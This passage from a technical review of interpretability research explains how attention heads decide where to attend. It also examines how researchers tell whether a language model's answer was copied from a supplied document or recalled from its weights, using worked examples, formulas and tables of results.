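Suppose an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 1.5 at the second "Aunt". At "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 2 and a feature for first names has an activation of 1. If the head's weights give these pairs values of 0.8 and 0.4, the score is

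$$1.5 \times 2 \times 0.8 + 1.5 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0$$

Most of the score comes from Sally being an aunt, and a smaller part comes from "Sally" being a name.

Real attention scores have many more terms. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest. The features also don't account for the whole score in many current models, because these models build the positions of the two tokens directly into the query and key calculation.

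### Which heads carry an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads mattered. A transcoder graph makes those heads hard to identify because each edge sums over every path between two features. The features can be many layers apart, and information can travel between them through any sequence of heads in the intervening layers. In a model with 10 heads per layer, a path across five layers can go through any one head or none at each layer, which allows $11^5 = 161{,}051$ sequences, even before counting the token positions that each could visit.

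Kamath and colleagues solved this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A path then goes through at most one head before it reaches another set of features. The part of an edge that attention carries from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^{\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

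where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight with which head $h$ reads from the source position. Each term in the sum is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. For example, take activations of 2 and 1 and two heads whose OV circuits both give a value of 0.5. If one head has an attention weight of 0.8 and the other 0.1, their loadings are 0.8 and 0.1, so the first head carries about 89% of the total.

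Using SAEs instead of transcoders gives a less reliable account of the feedforward layers. A transcoder turns the link between two features into an activation times a fixed weight. With SAEs, the link has to pass through the original feedforward layer, which is not linear, so researchers use a gradient that may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret. This matters when researchers want to know whether an answer came from memory, since feedforward layers hold much of what a model has learned.

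They also tried SAEs on the attention outputs and multi-token transcoders, two alternatives that add features for attention itself. In both, reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

### Why the model attended to "Sally"

The new graphs show the copying as two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the "Aunt" just before it, because features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. These heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because the earlier heads marked it as an aunt's.

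To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two positions, roughly 3–10% of all heads in the model. They changed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores, so the name was still there to copy. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

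This is stronger evidence than most of the interventions on earlier graphs, because the researchers changed only the reason for attending, not the content. It also shows that a small change in attention can switch the source of an output. "Sally" came from the prompt, but the replacement names presumably came from the model's general knowledge of what aunts are called.

It is less satisfying that so many heads were needed. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start doing so and compensate. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads let the team get the same effect with fewer than half as many.

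Several interactions can also independently direct a head's attention to the same token. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model adds "Sue". One interaction pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and another pairs features for the names of aunts and uncles. Either could direct attention to "Sue", so removing one might change little even though it contributed to the attention score.

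The two positions need not match exactly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing what a head does across a wide range of texts. They found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match "aunt" with "uncle", or a word with its translation. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words have the same vowel sound. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

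### How the model picks B

For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of heads that carried the information about B to the end of the prompt. These heads' attention scores depended mainly on "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. Part of the score came from the constant term on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency.

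The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and activated them on those of option A or option C, and the model's answer changed to that option. In each case the letter still came from the prompt, so an ordinary attribution graph would presumably trace a wrong answer of "A" to the letter A, just as it traced "B" to the letter B.

To find out why the model treated 1945 as the correct answer, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features to a feature for 1945 as the end of World War II, active on the same token, and to features for the end of the war in the question. They could not trace these features further back because error nodes hid what had reached the 1945 token from elsewhere in the prompt. The features they found suggest that the model recalled the date, but the graph does not show the step where the stored fact comes in.

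That gap would matter if the prompt also contained a sentence giving the date. The model could then have marked 1945 as correct because of that sentence or because of its own knowledge. The letter B would reach the output by the same path in both cases, and the "correct answer" features might too. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know what activated those features.

Luger and colleagues later examined one of these answer-selecting heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to play a more general role, attending to content the model had already marked as relevant and copying it. In a sentiment classification task, for instance, it matched a different pair of features but did much the same thing. They think this is a single behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and are not fully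 convinced.

If they are right, many answers could depend on both sources, as "B" does. The head copies a word from the prompt, but that word may be relevant because of a stored fact, another part of the prompt, or both.

### Stored facts that direct attention

In the multiple-choice example, the model seems to have recalled the fact first and then used it to direct attention. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered "No". They expected the model to recall the color of bananas first here too, and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

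In both versions, the path to the answer started from features at the word "banana", and the differences between those features did not explain the different answers. One group of attention heads, which the researchers called concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow version, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red version. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and pairing it with "red" did the opposite. Suppressing one "yellow" feature and activating one "red" feature on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

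A graph with frozen attention would miss this, because the comparison between bananas and colors happens in the scores that set the attention patterns. It is less clear where the model stores the fact that bananas are yellow. The query and key weights of the concordance heads tend to give matching directions higher scores in general, and the same heads responded to whether the sum 18+5=23 was correct. The heads may therefore only compare two representations, in which case earlier layers must already have added information about yellow to the representation of "banana".

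Luger and colleagues studied another head whose attention depends on geography. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The head's query vector for a country had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the association already existed and the head reversed it.

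The attended word can be misleading, because it may hold information that came from a different word. In a real text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. The copied information may also include knowledge from the model's weights, in this case that the charity is Zambian.

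### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but a head's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3.0, as in the earlier calculation, and the only other candidate has a score of 1.0. Softmax gives "Sally" a weight of

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{1}} \approx 0.88$$

If the prompt also mentions an Aunt Ruth with a score of 3.0, the attention weight for "Sally" falls to about 0.47. The score for "Sally" stays the same, and QK attribution still splits it into 2.4 and 0.6.

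Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that decided the outcome. They also left open how the model uses position, which it might need to pick the more recent of two aunts. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues point out that their tool would not reveal such a rule either, because they examine one pair of tokens at a time.

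Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between tokens for a head's attention. Their method, ACC++, works on the original model without SAEs or transcoders. It splits what each earlier component wrote into signals, each along a direction that the head's QK circuit can detect. It then removes the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the head no longer attends strongly to the chosen token. A signal counts as important only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to the other tokens' scores.

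Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which also answers "Austin". The feedforward part of layer 17 wrote a signal at the last word, "is", that caused a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas". This head then moved "Austin" to the end of the prompt. As with "Tokyo" in GPT-2, attention moved a recalled fact from the position of a word that cued the fact without stating it. Here, though, the trace also includes the signal that made the head attend to that word.

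However, ACC++ does not trace what caused a feedforward layer to write a signal, so it cannot follow the recall. The signals are also hard to interpret. On a different task, an automated test found a meaningful description for only 31% of the signals in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small. In the Dallas circuit, descriptions such as "predictable continuations" explain little about why the model relied on that word.

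### Replacing, thinning and comparing attention

Multi-token transcoders are one of several other methods that make attention easier to analyze, but they don't explain the attention patterns, which they take from the original model. Kamath and colleagues decided against using them for their graphs. They give each feature its own mixture of a layer's attention heads, so researchers can see both where a feature picks up information and where it puts it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, which may be another reason why so many heads were involved in copying "Sally".

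Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues replace a model's attention with thousands of small heads, few of which are active at once. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* project combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026, and Neuronpedia now offers Lorsa heads as the attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. The risk is that a Lorsa head attends to a token for a different reason than the original heads did.

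Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is open or closed. They then trained the model further, penalizing open gates while keeping its prediction loss close to the original value. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used 0.44%, with slightly higher losses.

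The remaining links were much easier to trace. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a string of letters required 9 heads instead of 61. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. Attributing a graph's edges to heads took several minutes instead of several hours.

These results describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original. It is reassuring, though, that one of them resembles an earlier finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues found that features for "opposite" and "large" helped determine which position the heads read from. Kamath and colleagues had found that Haiku uses features for "opposite" to direct attention when it gives the antonym of the French word "petit". When they suppressed those features,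 the model began to predict synonyms instead.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, leave the model unchanged and need no trained features. They collect query and key vectors for cases in which some property matches and cases in which it does not, then compare the two averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

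If everything else is equal on average, the difference isolates the directions in which that property affects the score. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one direction was enough for a category such as fruits or animals.

Lee and colleagues also used prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. Linking an object to its box is similar to linking 1945 with the letter B, and Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that such a link might let the model attend directly to the letter. Lee and colleagues found one set of directions for the order of the boxes and another for the identity of the object. Swapping both between two boxes moved most of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

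The method can also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to the object and an unexplained remainder. But researchers have to choose the properties in advance. They could use the method to test whether a link between 1945 and B helps the model answer the World War II question, but it would not have revealed the "correct answer" features to anyone who did not already suspect they existed.

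## Answers to questions about a supplied document

A model answering a question about a document can copy the answer from the text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally", or recall it, as Haiku recalled "Austin". Many systems supply documents so that the model will not rely on recall. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. But if a passage contains a fact the model also knows, the answer looks the same whether the model copied it or recalled it.

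To tell whether a model answered from the passage or from what it learned in training, most researchers change the answer in the passage so that the two conflict. They then look for the parts of the model responsible for its reply. They mostly study whole attention heads and feedforward layers, so their circuits are coarser than attribution graphs.

### A false answer and a missing one

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose answers are words in a supplied passage. They took 1,000 factual questions, such as where the mountain Vinson Massif is located. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a passage for each question, and edited the passages in two ways.

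| Wording in the passage | Expected answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Located in Antarctica" (original) | Antarctica | Passage, weights or both |
| "Located in Africa" | Africa | Passage |
| "Located in —" | Antarctica | Weights |

The researchers used the passages with a false answer to find a context circuit and the passages with a dash to find a memory circuit. They did this by path patching:

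1. Run the model on the edited passage and the question.
2. Run it on a corrupted version, in which unrelated words replace the subject and the answer.
3. Copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the first run. Hold every other component at its original value, so that only the direct effect on the output changes.
4. Record the probability $P$ that the model still gives its original answer. The component's score is the average of $1 - P$ over all the questions.

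They then combined the highest-scoring components until the joint score was high enough. The models were Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, all small open models.

The context circuit was small. Patching about ten attention heads gave a score above 0.95, meaning the average probability of the original answer fell below 5%. The memory circuit needed more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score. Feedforward layers mattered more for memory in all three models. They had little direct effect on answers from the passage in Vicuna and Phi-3, but in Llama-3-8B the last feedforward layer alone scored 0.9 on those answers.

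The component lists from Basu and colleagues show that the overlap between the circuits is not negligible, although they describe it as low. Each context circuit has 14 heads, of which three are also in the memory circuit for Vicuna, four for Phi-3 and six for Llama-3-8B. Llama's memory circuit has 83 of the model's 1,024 heads, so we would expect only about one shared head by chance. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also argues against a clean division, reporting that individual heads carry both stored knowledge and information from the context.

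The memory passages don't test recall alone either. The Vinson Massif passage still mentions the Ellsworth Mountains and an "icy landscape", both of which could cue "Antarctica". The model also had instructions to answer only from the passage, so it was going against them when it filled the gap from memory. The memory circuit may be different when no passage is supplied.

To test the division, Basu and colleagues tried to switch the model from memory to the passage. They used the passages with a dash in place of the answer and multiplied the attention scores at the dash by ten in the top three attention layers of the context circuit. The model then took its answer from the passage for 92% of the questions. Removing the direct effect of the top memory feedforward layers did the same for 68%. These rates suggest that the components affect which source the model uses. However, the edited passages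 in the paper's examples contain only the dash where the answer should be, so an "answer from the passage" may sometimes have been a punctuation mark.

### Attribution from one attention head

Some heads in the context circuit concentrated their attention on the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this to build AttnAttrib, which relies on a single head per model, such as head 30 in layer 18 of Vicuna. As the model writes each token of its answer, the method finds the span of the passage this head attends to most. It then ranks these spans and returns the top ones as the source.

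AttnAttrib needs no extra runs of the model, unlike methods that delete passages one at a time. Basu and colleagues compared it with asking the model to cite its source, measuring the similarity between sentences, and using gradients. It did better than all three on Natural Questions (real Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles), on NQ-Swap (the same kind of question with the answer in the article replaced) and on simple questions from HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 20% higher than the baselines'. It did worse on questions that require several facts. For Llama-3-8B, F1 fell from 0.59 on questions with one reasoning step to 0.43 on those with five.

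These scores measure whether the head finds the right sentence, not whether the model used it. Basu and colleagues found that the head still attended strongly to the answer's position when the model's answer came from its weights, even if that position held only a dash. AttnAttrib could therefore return a plausible source sentence for such an answer. They also raised accuracy by up to 9% by adding the highlighted text to the prompt.

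Earlier work on "retrieval heads" has a similar problem. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that copy information from the input to the output, using tests that hide a sentence in a long document. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the definition in which a head counts as retrieving if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same as the token the model writes next. If the model could have answered without the document, a head could meet both conditions without having caused the output.

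A method that always reads the same head will presumably miss some copying, because Lin and colleagues also found that the heads doing the retrieval change from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were retrieving at each token, but 238 different heads did so at some point. The sets for neighbouring tokens had a Jaccard similarity (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) of only 0.28. When the researchers masked the heads retrieving at each step, the model began to use other heads, including some of the usual retrieval heads, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

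### In-context heads and parametric heads

Attention weights show where a head reads but not how much that affects the answer. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, instead measured each head's relevance to the answer. Their method starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the model, dividing the logit among the components that produced it. They kept only the positive contributions and compared two conditions:

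$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\right]$$

Here $R_h$ is the relevance of head $h$. In the open-book condition, the model has a passage with a false answer and repeats it. In the closed-book condition, it has no passage and gives the true answer. The researchers called the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". Each group was about 10–15% of the model's heads.

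The two groups cannot overlap because they come from opposite ends of one ranking, so the lack of overlap doesn't show whether models use separate heads. Suppose one head has an average relevance of 0.8 open-book and 0.1 closed-book. Its difference is 0.7, so it counts as an in-context head. Another head has a relevance of 0.8 in both conditions. Its difference is zero, so it is in neither group, even though it is just as important for using the passage.

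Evidence for the division has to come from removing heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using questions from NQ-Swap and TriviaQA. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant type reduced recall (how much of the reference answer appears in the response) by 14–64%, depending on the setting, and removing 100 reduced it by 44–69%. Removing random heads had almost no effect. Encouragingly, removing the selected heads also reduced recall on TriviaQA, even though the researchers chose them using only NQ-Swap.

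The in-context and parametric heads were not fully independent. Removing the parametric heads barely affected open-book answers, and recall even rose slightly when the passage contained a false answer. But removing the in-context heads noticeably reduced closed-book recall, where there is no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that some of these heads process the question itself. In one of their examples, a passage describes the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter and the question asks what he has worked as. The model has to recognise that the question asks for an occupation before it can answer either "boxer" or "firefighter".

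The researchers divided the in-context heads into task heads, which process the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer. Task heads were more common in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. An active in-context head is therefore not by itself a sign that the answer came from the passage.

### Feedforward layers and the passage

In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined which components change when a passage loses its most important sentence. Their result differs from the view that feedforward layers matter mainly for memory, which Basu and colleagues' results might suggest.

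They measured change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. The JSD ranges from 0, when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, to 1 bit. For example, if deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "two" from 90% to 10%, and "four" has the remaining probability in both cases, the JSD is about 0.53 bits.

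Li and colleagues first deleted each sentence $c_i$ in turn and added up the divergences over all the tokens $r_j$ of the original response:

$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\left(p(r_j \mid C, Q) \,\|\, p(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, Q)\right)$$

In this formula, $C$ is the passage and $Q$ is the question. The sentence with the highest total is taken as the source. In tests on four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, this method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods and up to three times faster. The questions came from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

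They then removed that sentence again and used the logit lens to measure how much the output of each attention head and feedforward layer changed. The most affected heads were mostly in the later layers. The middle and later feedforward layers also changed considerably. Switching off the layers with higher scores tended to reduce attribution accuracy more.

This does not contradict Basu and colleagues, because path patching at the last token measures a component's direct effect on the model's output, while the divergence measures whether the component's own output depends on the sentence. A feedforward layer takes in information that attention has moved from the passage, so its output can change with the passage even if it adds only stored knowledge.

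One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a layer is recalling a fact or rewording the supplied passage. Given a passage stating that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", Qwen2-1.5B wrote "A mosquito has two wings." The word "two" accounted for the largest divergence, so its probability depended on the passage. The last two feedforward layers made "two" more likely, which Li and colleagues interpret as a contribution from parametric knowledge. But the layers might have turned "a pair" into "two", recalled a fact about mosquitoes, or done both.

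Li and colleagues also propose a rule for detecting answers that don't depend on the passage. They would label an answer "low-evidence" if removing any single sentence changes the output by less than 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model answered from memory or the passage was irrelevant. The rule seems useful as a warning but not conclusive, because a small change can also mean that another sentence states the same fact, as with the deletion test.

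### Scores for detecting unsupported answers

Sun and colleagues (2025) designed ReDeEP to detect RAG errors using the division between attention and feedforward layers. It gives an answer one score for use of the passage and another for use of stored knowledge. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) built on these scores and calculated them for whole sentences of the response.

The external context score starts with a response sentence $r$ and one attention head $h$ in layer $l$. It finds the part of the document, $c^*$, to which the head attends most, and measures how similar the two are in meaning:

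$$\text{ECS}^{l,h}_r = \cos\left(e(r),\, e(c^*)\right)$$

The function $e$ turns text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors with high cosine similarity. A head therefore scores high only if it attends to text that is similar in meaning to the response.

The parametric knowledge score compares the model's predictions before and after a feedforward layer. With $p$ for the next-token probabilities that the logit lens gives, the score for token $t$ at layer $l$ is

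$$\text{PKS}^{l}_t = \text{JSD}\left(p(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}) \,\|\, p(x^{(l+1,t)})\right)$$

and the score for a sentence is the average over its tokens. The more a feedforward layer changes the prediction, the more stored knowledge it is supposed to have added.

The external context score is based on the assumption that if a head attends to a passage and the response resembles it, the model used the passage. But in Basu and colleagues' experiments, a head attended to the right place even when the model answered from memory. If the model had also memorized the fact in the passage, its response would resemble the passage, and the score would be high whichever source the model used.

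The parametric knowledge score counts what feedforward layers add as coming from memory, but these layers also do arithmetic on numbers in the prompt. If a user asks how much revenue grew between two years in a financial report, calculating the answer could raise the score even though both figures came from the report.

The scores may still help find errors. Tan and colleagues tested them on FinQA, a set of questions about the financial reports of large US companies. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote the answers, and a detection tool and two language models labeled unsupported sentences. Unsupported answers had higher parametric scores in later feedforward layers and lower external context scores. Tan and colleagues then trained a classifier on scores from all 28 layers and 448 attention heads.

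They also used Qwen's scores to check answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives F1 scores, including those of two other detectors, for detecting responses with unsupported content.

| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect, using Qwen3-0.6B's scores | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 84.4 | 76.9 |

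The classifier gets more information from the small model than asking it directly does, but the classifier's precision was only about 63–64%, so more than a third of the responses it flagged were false alarms.

Qwen's activations can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini copied a figure or recalled it, because they come from a different model with different weights. Tan and colleagues assume that any model's signals can indicate how far a response relies on its document, but Qwen's signals presumably indicate whether the document supports the response. A fact that GPT-4.1 mini recalled correctly would rightly count as supported for this purpose if it also appeared in the document.

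### Features that read an agent's memory

The studies discussed so far examined heads, layers or scores. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used transcoder features and attribution graphs to study how AI agents use notes from earlier conversations. The system retrieves these notes, which developers call "memory", as text and adds them to the prompt, so they are a contextual source.

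The agents used mem0, a framework that divides the work into three model calls. The Write call extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the retrieved facts. Mao and colleagues built 200 graphs for each operation in each of six Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, using only examples the models got right. They looked for features that recurred across the graphs, then switched off the top ten and compared the effect with switching off random features at the same layers.

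The table gives the difference in effect for the Qwen-3 models. A value near zero means the selected features mattered no more than random ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that circuits for deciding what to do with a fact appear in smaller models than circuits for extracting or using it. The order was the same in Gemma-3. The values for Write are lower in the larger models, probably because these models spread the work over more features rather than because the circuits are weaker. Switching off more features had a larger effect in these models.

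As in the standard graphs, the researchers froze the attention patterns. They present this as a deliberate choice, meant to show how feedforward features transform information after attention brings it to a position. This lets them compare models and operations, but the graphs leave out how the model selected one retrieved fact over another. The smallest Qwen model answered 34% of questions correctly in the full pipeline, yet its Read features had no detectable effect. Attention may have done most of the computation, or the model may have spread it over many features, and the graph cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

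In the 8-billion-parameter model, the Write and Read circuits shared a group of features around layer 34. Mao and colleagues call this group a hub and think the model uses it to base its output on any supplied text. When they copied the hub's activations from one question to another, 110 of 200 Read predictions changed, but none changed to the other question's answer. The hub therefore seems to affect how the model uses the context without containing the answer.

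They also tested prompts in which a stored note contradicted what the model had learned in training. Weakening the hub's activity along a direction associated with the notes moved the 8-billion-parameter model away from the note's answer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers could shift the balance toward either the note or what the model had learned. But when they supplied the same facts as an ordinary short document, the direction found with the notes had the opposite effect in the 8-billion-parameter model. A direction that controls the use of context in one prompt format may therefore be misleading in another.

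Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to diagnose mistakes. For each wrong answer, they switched off the features for Write, Manage and Read in turn during the final call, and attributed the mistake to the operation whose features had the largest effect on the answer. This identified the right operation in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's records, a difference of only about six cases. The diagnosis also concerns which step failed, so it would not show whether a correct answer came from a note or from the weights.

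### From conflict to agreement

Models don't consistently resolve conflicts between a supplied document and what they learned in training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that models tend to suppress learned knowledge whenever there is a context, even an irrelevant one. Earlier research had found that models rely on their weights for facts they are confident about and on the context for less familiar ones. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) traces such behaviour to the training data. In its experiments, models learned to handle conflicts well only if the training documents repeated information, contained some inconsistencies, and covered some facts much more often than others.

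The losing source may also stay active inside the model. In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect whether a particular name or other entity was present in a model's activations. They found that different sets of attention heads carried contextual and parametric knowledge between tokens, and that heads competed only within each type. When the sources conflicted, traces of both answers persisted through the layers. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because a model can keep information it doesn't express. However, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

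Zhao and colleagues found that when the sources agreed, the shared answer accumulated gradually, and the amount that accumulated determined its influence on the output. In a simplified example, the context route adds 3 to the logit of the passage's answer, the memory route adds 2 to the logit of "Antarctica", and another candidate has a logit of 1.

| | Passage gives "Africa" | Passage gives "Antarctica" |
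|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Africa" | 3 | 0 |
| Logit of "Antarctica" | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Model's answer | Africa | Antarctica |
| Answer without the context route | Antarctica | Antarctica |
| Answer without the memory route | Africa | Antarctica |

With the first passage, removing the context route changes the answer, so we can reasonably attribute "Africa" to the passage. With the second, both routes contribute to the answer and removing either one leaves it unchanged, so we can't attribute "Antarctica" to a single source. We could still report that the passage supplied three-fifths of the logit, but only if the contributions add up to the logit and we can measure them on this prompt.

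The proportions found in experiments with conflicting sources may not hold when the sources agree. A contradiction may itself change how the model works, for example by making it less confident or by directing attention to the unexpected word. Some heads also contribute to both routes. The stronger results, such as the effects of removing in-context heads, show which components the model needed when only one source could supply the answer. Researchers can use these results to choose which components to examine on a new prompt, but not to determine how much each one contributed there.

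Comparing the output with the supplied passage doesn't show where an answer came from when the passage largely agrees with what the model learned in training. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) classified sentences in models' responses as contextual or parametric (drawn from training) by their similarity to the supplied text, and acknowledged that the two are hard to distinguish in such cases. Brink and colleagues object that prompts with conflicting sources mix the question of where an answer came from with the question of how the model settles a disagreement. To check a method on sources that agree, researchers need examples where they can establish the answer's source without relying on a contradiction.

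## Answers found in both the prompt and the weights

If a user asks for the capital of France and supplies a passage that names Paris, the answer is in both the passage and the weights. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one cause, each sufficient on its own. Overdetermined answers are probably common, because people often supply documents about things the training data also covered, but conflict experiments exclude them by design.

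### Equal contributions with unequal effects

Suppose the passage adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", the model's memory adds another 3, and the only rival, "Lyon", has a logit of 2. The probability of "Paris" is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{2}} \approx 0.982$$

If we remove the passage, the logit of "Paris" falls to 3 and its probability to 0.731, so its log-probability drops by about 0.30. If the model had never learned the fact, the passage would still add 3 to the logit, but removing it would lower the log-probability by about 1.81.

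| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" with the passage | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Logit of "Paris" without the passage | 3 | 0 |
| Probability with the passage | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| Probability without the passage | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Drop in log-probability | 0.30 | 1.81 |
| Passage's contribution to the logit | 3 | 3 |

The passage makes the same contribution in both columns, but its deletion-test score is six times higher in the second. When memory alone brings the probability to 73%, the passage can raise it by at most 27 percentage points.

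A source's contribution is what it added to the answer in the actual run. A source is necessary if the model would have answered differently without it, and sufficient if the model would have given the same answer with that source alone. In the first column, the passage and the memory are each sufficient and neither is necessary. If we raise the logit of "Lyon" from 2 to 4, their contributions stay the same, but both sources become necessary and neither is sufficient, because "Paris" still wins with a logit of 6 from both sources but would lose with 3 from only one.

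The effects of the separate deletions also don't sum to the effect of deleting both. The drop is 0.30 when either the passage or the memory is removed alone, but 2.11 when both are removed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each source's effect over the possible orders of removal. Here, removing a source causes a drop of 0.30 if it goes first and 1.81 if it goes second, so each source gets (0.30 + 1.81) / 2 ≈ 1.05, which seems fair. But calculating this requires removing the memory, which no edit to the prompt can do.

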